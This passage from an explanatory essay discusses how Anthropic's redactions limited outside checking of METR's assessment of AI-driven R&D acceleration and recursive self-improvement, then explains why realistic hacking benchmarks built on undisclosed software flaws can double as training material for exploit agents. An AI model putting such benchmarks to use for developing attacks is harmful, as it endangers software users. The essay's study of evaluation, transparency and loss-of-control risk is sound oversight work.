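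The most important recent case of restricted results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen people there. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

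Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to tell readers when the redactions affected its findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said these details were confidential and could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the removed evidence as important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

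Readers can examine mainly the merged index. METR's estimate from it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the assumptions, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic would need eleven months to make what used to be a year's progress at the low end of that range, and about four months at the high end. Some evidence that could help readers choose between these possibilities is missing, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

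The missing analysis of bottlenecks may be the greatest loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anyone forecasting the next two years needs to know whether that is right, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also quotes Cotra, who read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, but readers can't properly check that either.

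The redactions may have kept useful methods from Anthropic's rivals, though outsiders can't tell how useful. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. The main conclusion, that a leading company is improving its models twice as fast, is still public and encourages rivals and investors, but the redactions removed much of the evidence that could have shown whether that encouragement was justified.

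Even so, the public learned more than it would have without METR. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from one of its figures that the speed-up was 1.97.

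Redactions haven't always mattered this much. Lucas Sato of METR said that those in its evaluation of GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but had removed nothing. The review assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were safe, which a rival can't easily use to build a better model. But evidence about why AI research is speeding up may show a rival how to do the same. Anthropic had faced this problem earlier with its Mythos model. *Over eight months of progress in two* recounts that the company credited a jump in the model's abilities to human researchers, and said its most direct evidence was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

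One compromise is to show the evidence in confidence to someone who can hold the company to account. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the "employee-like access" it gives METR as a substitute for publishing sensitive information. A committee of the British Parliament asked to see the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

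Confidential access would let the committee check METR's conclusions without helping Anthropic's rivals, but it would do less for the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Researchers will struggle to develop one if they can't see the evidence and argue about it.

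### Why convincing tests make good training material

Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious, undisclosed flaws in real software. Sceptics would find success on this version much harder to dismiss than success on a contest puzzle, because a puzzle's author plants the flaw and makes sure it can be found.

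The same realism makes the tasks valuable for training. A company building a better hacking agent, or a security product that finds flaws before attackers do, needs real programs with real flaws to train it on and an automatic way to tell whether an attack worked. The benchmark would supply both. Toy programs with planted flaws would be less useful for training, but they would also provide weaker evidence of an agent's hacking ability.

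Keeping such tasks private is expensive. Canal said that one unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 40, the size of Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. The test would stay hard only while the flaws remained secret and unrepaired. Even then, the secrecy might not slow developers much. One leading AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. A company that can do that doesn't need his benchmark for practice, though the public would still need it as a warning.

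Slow marking is a better way to keep a realistic test from becoming training material. A program can check in seconds whether a break-in succeeded, but people have to open and inspect the designs in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge there, and it passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted, so training a model on its verdicts would mostly reward failures. Better AI judges would remove this obstacle, and companies that sell training environments are already working on them.
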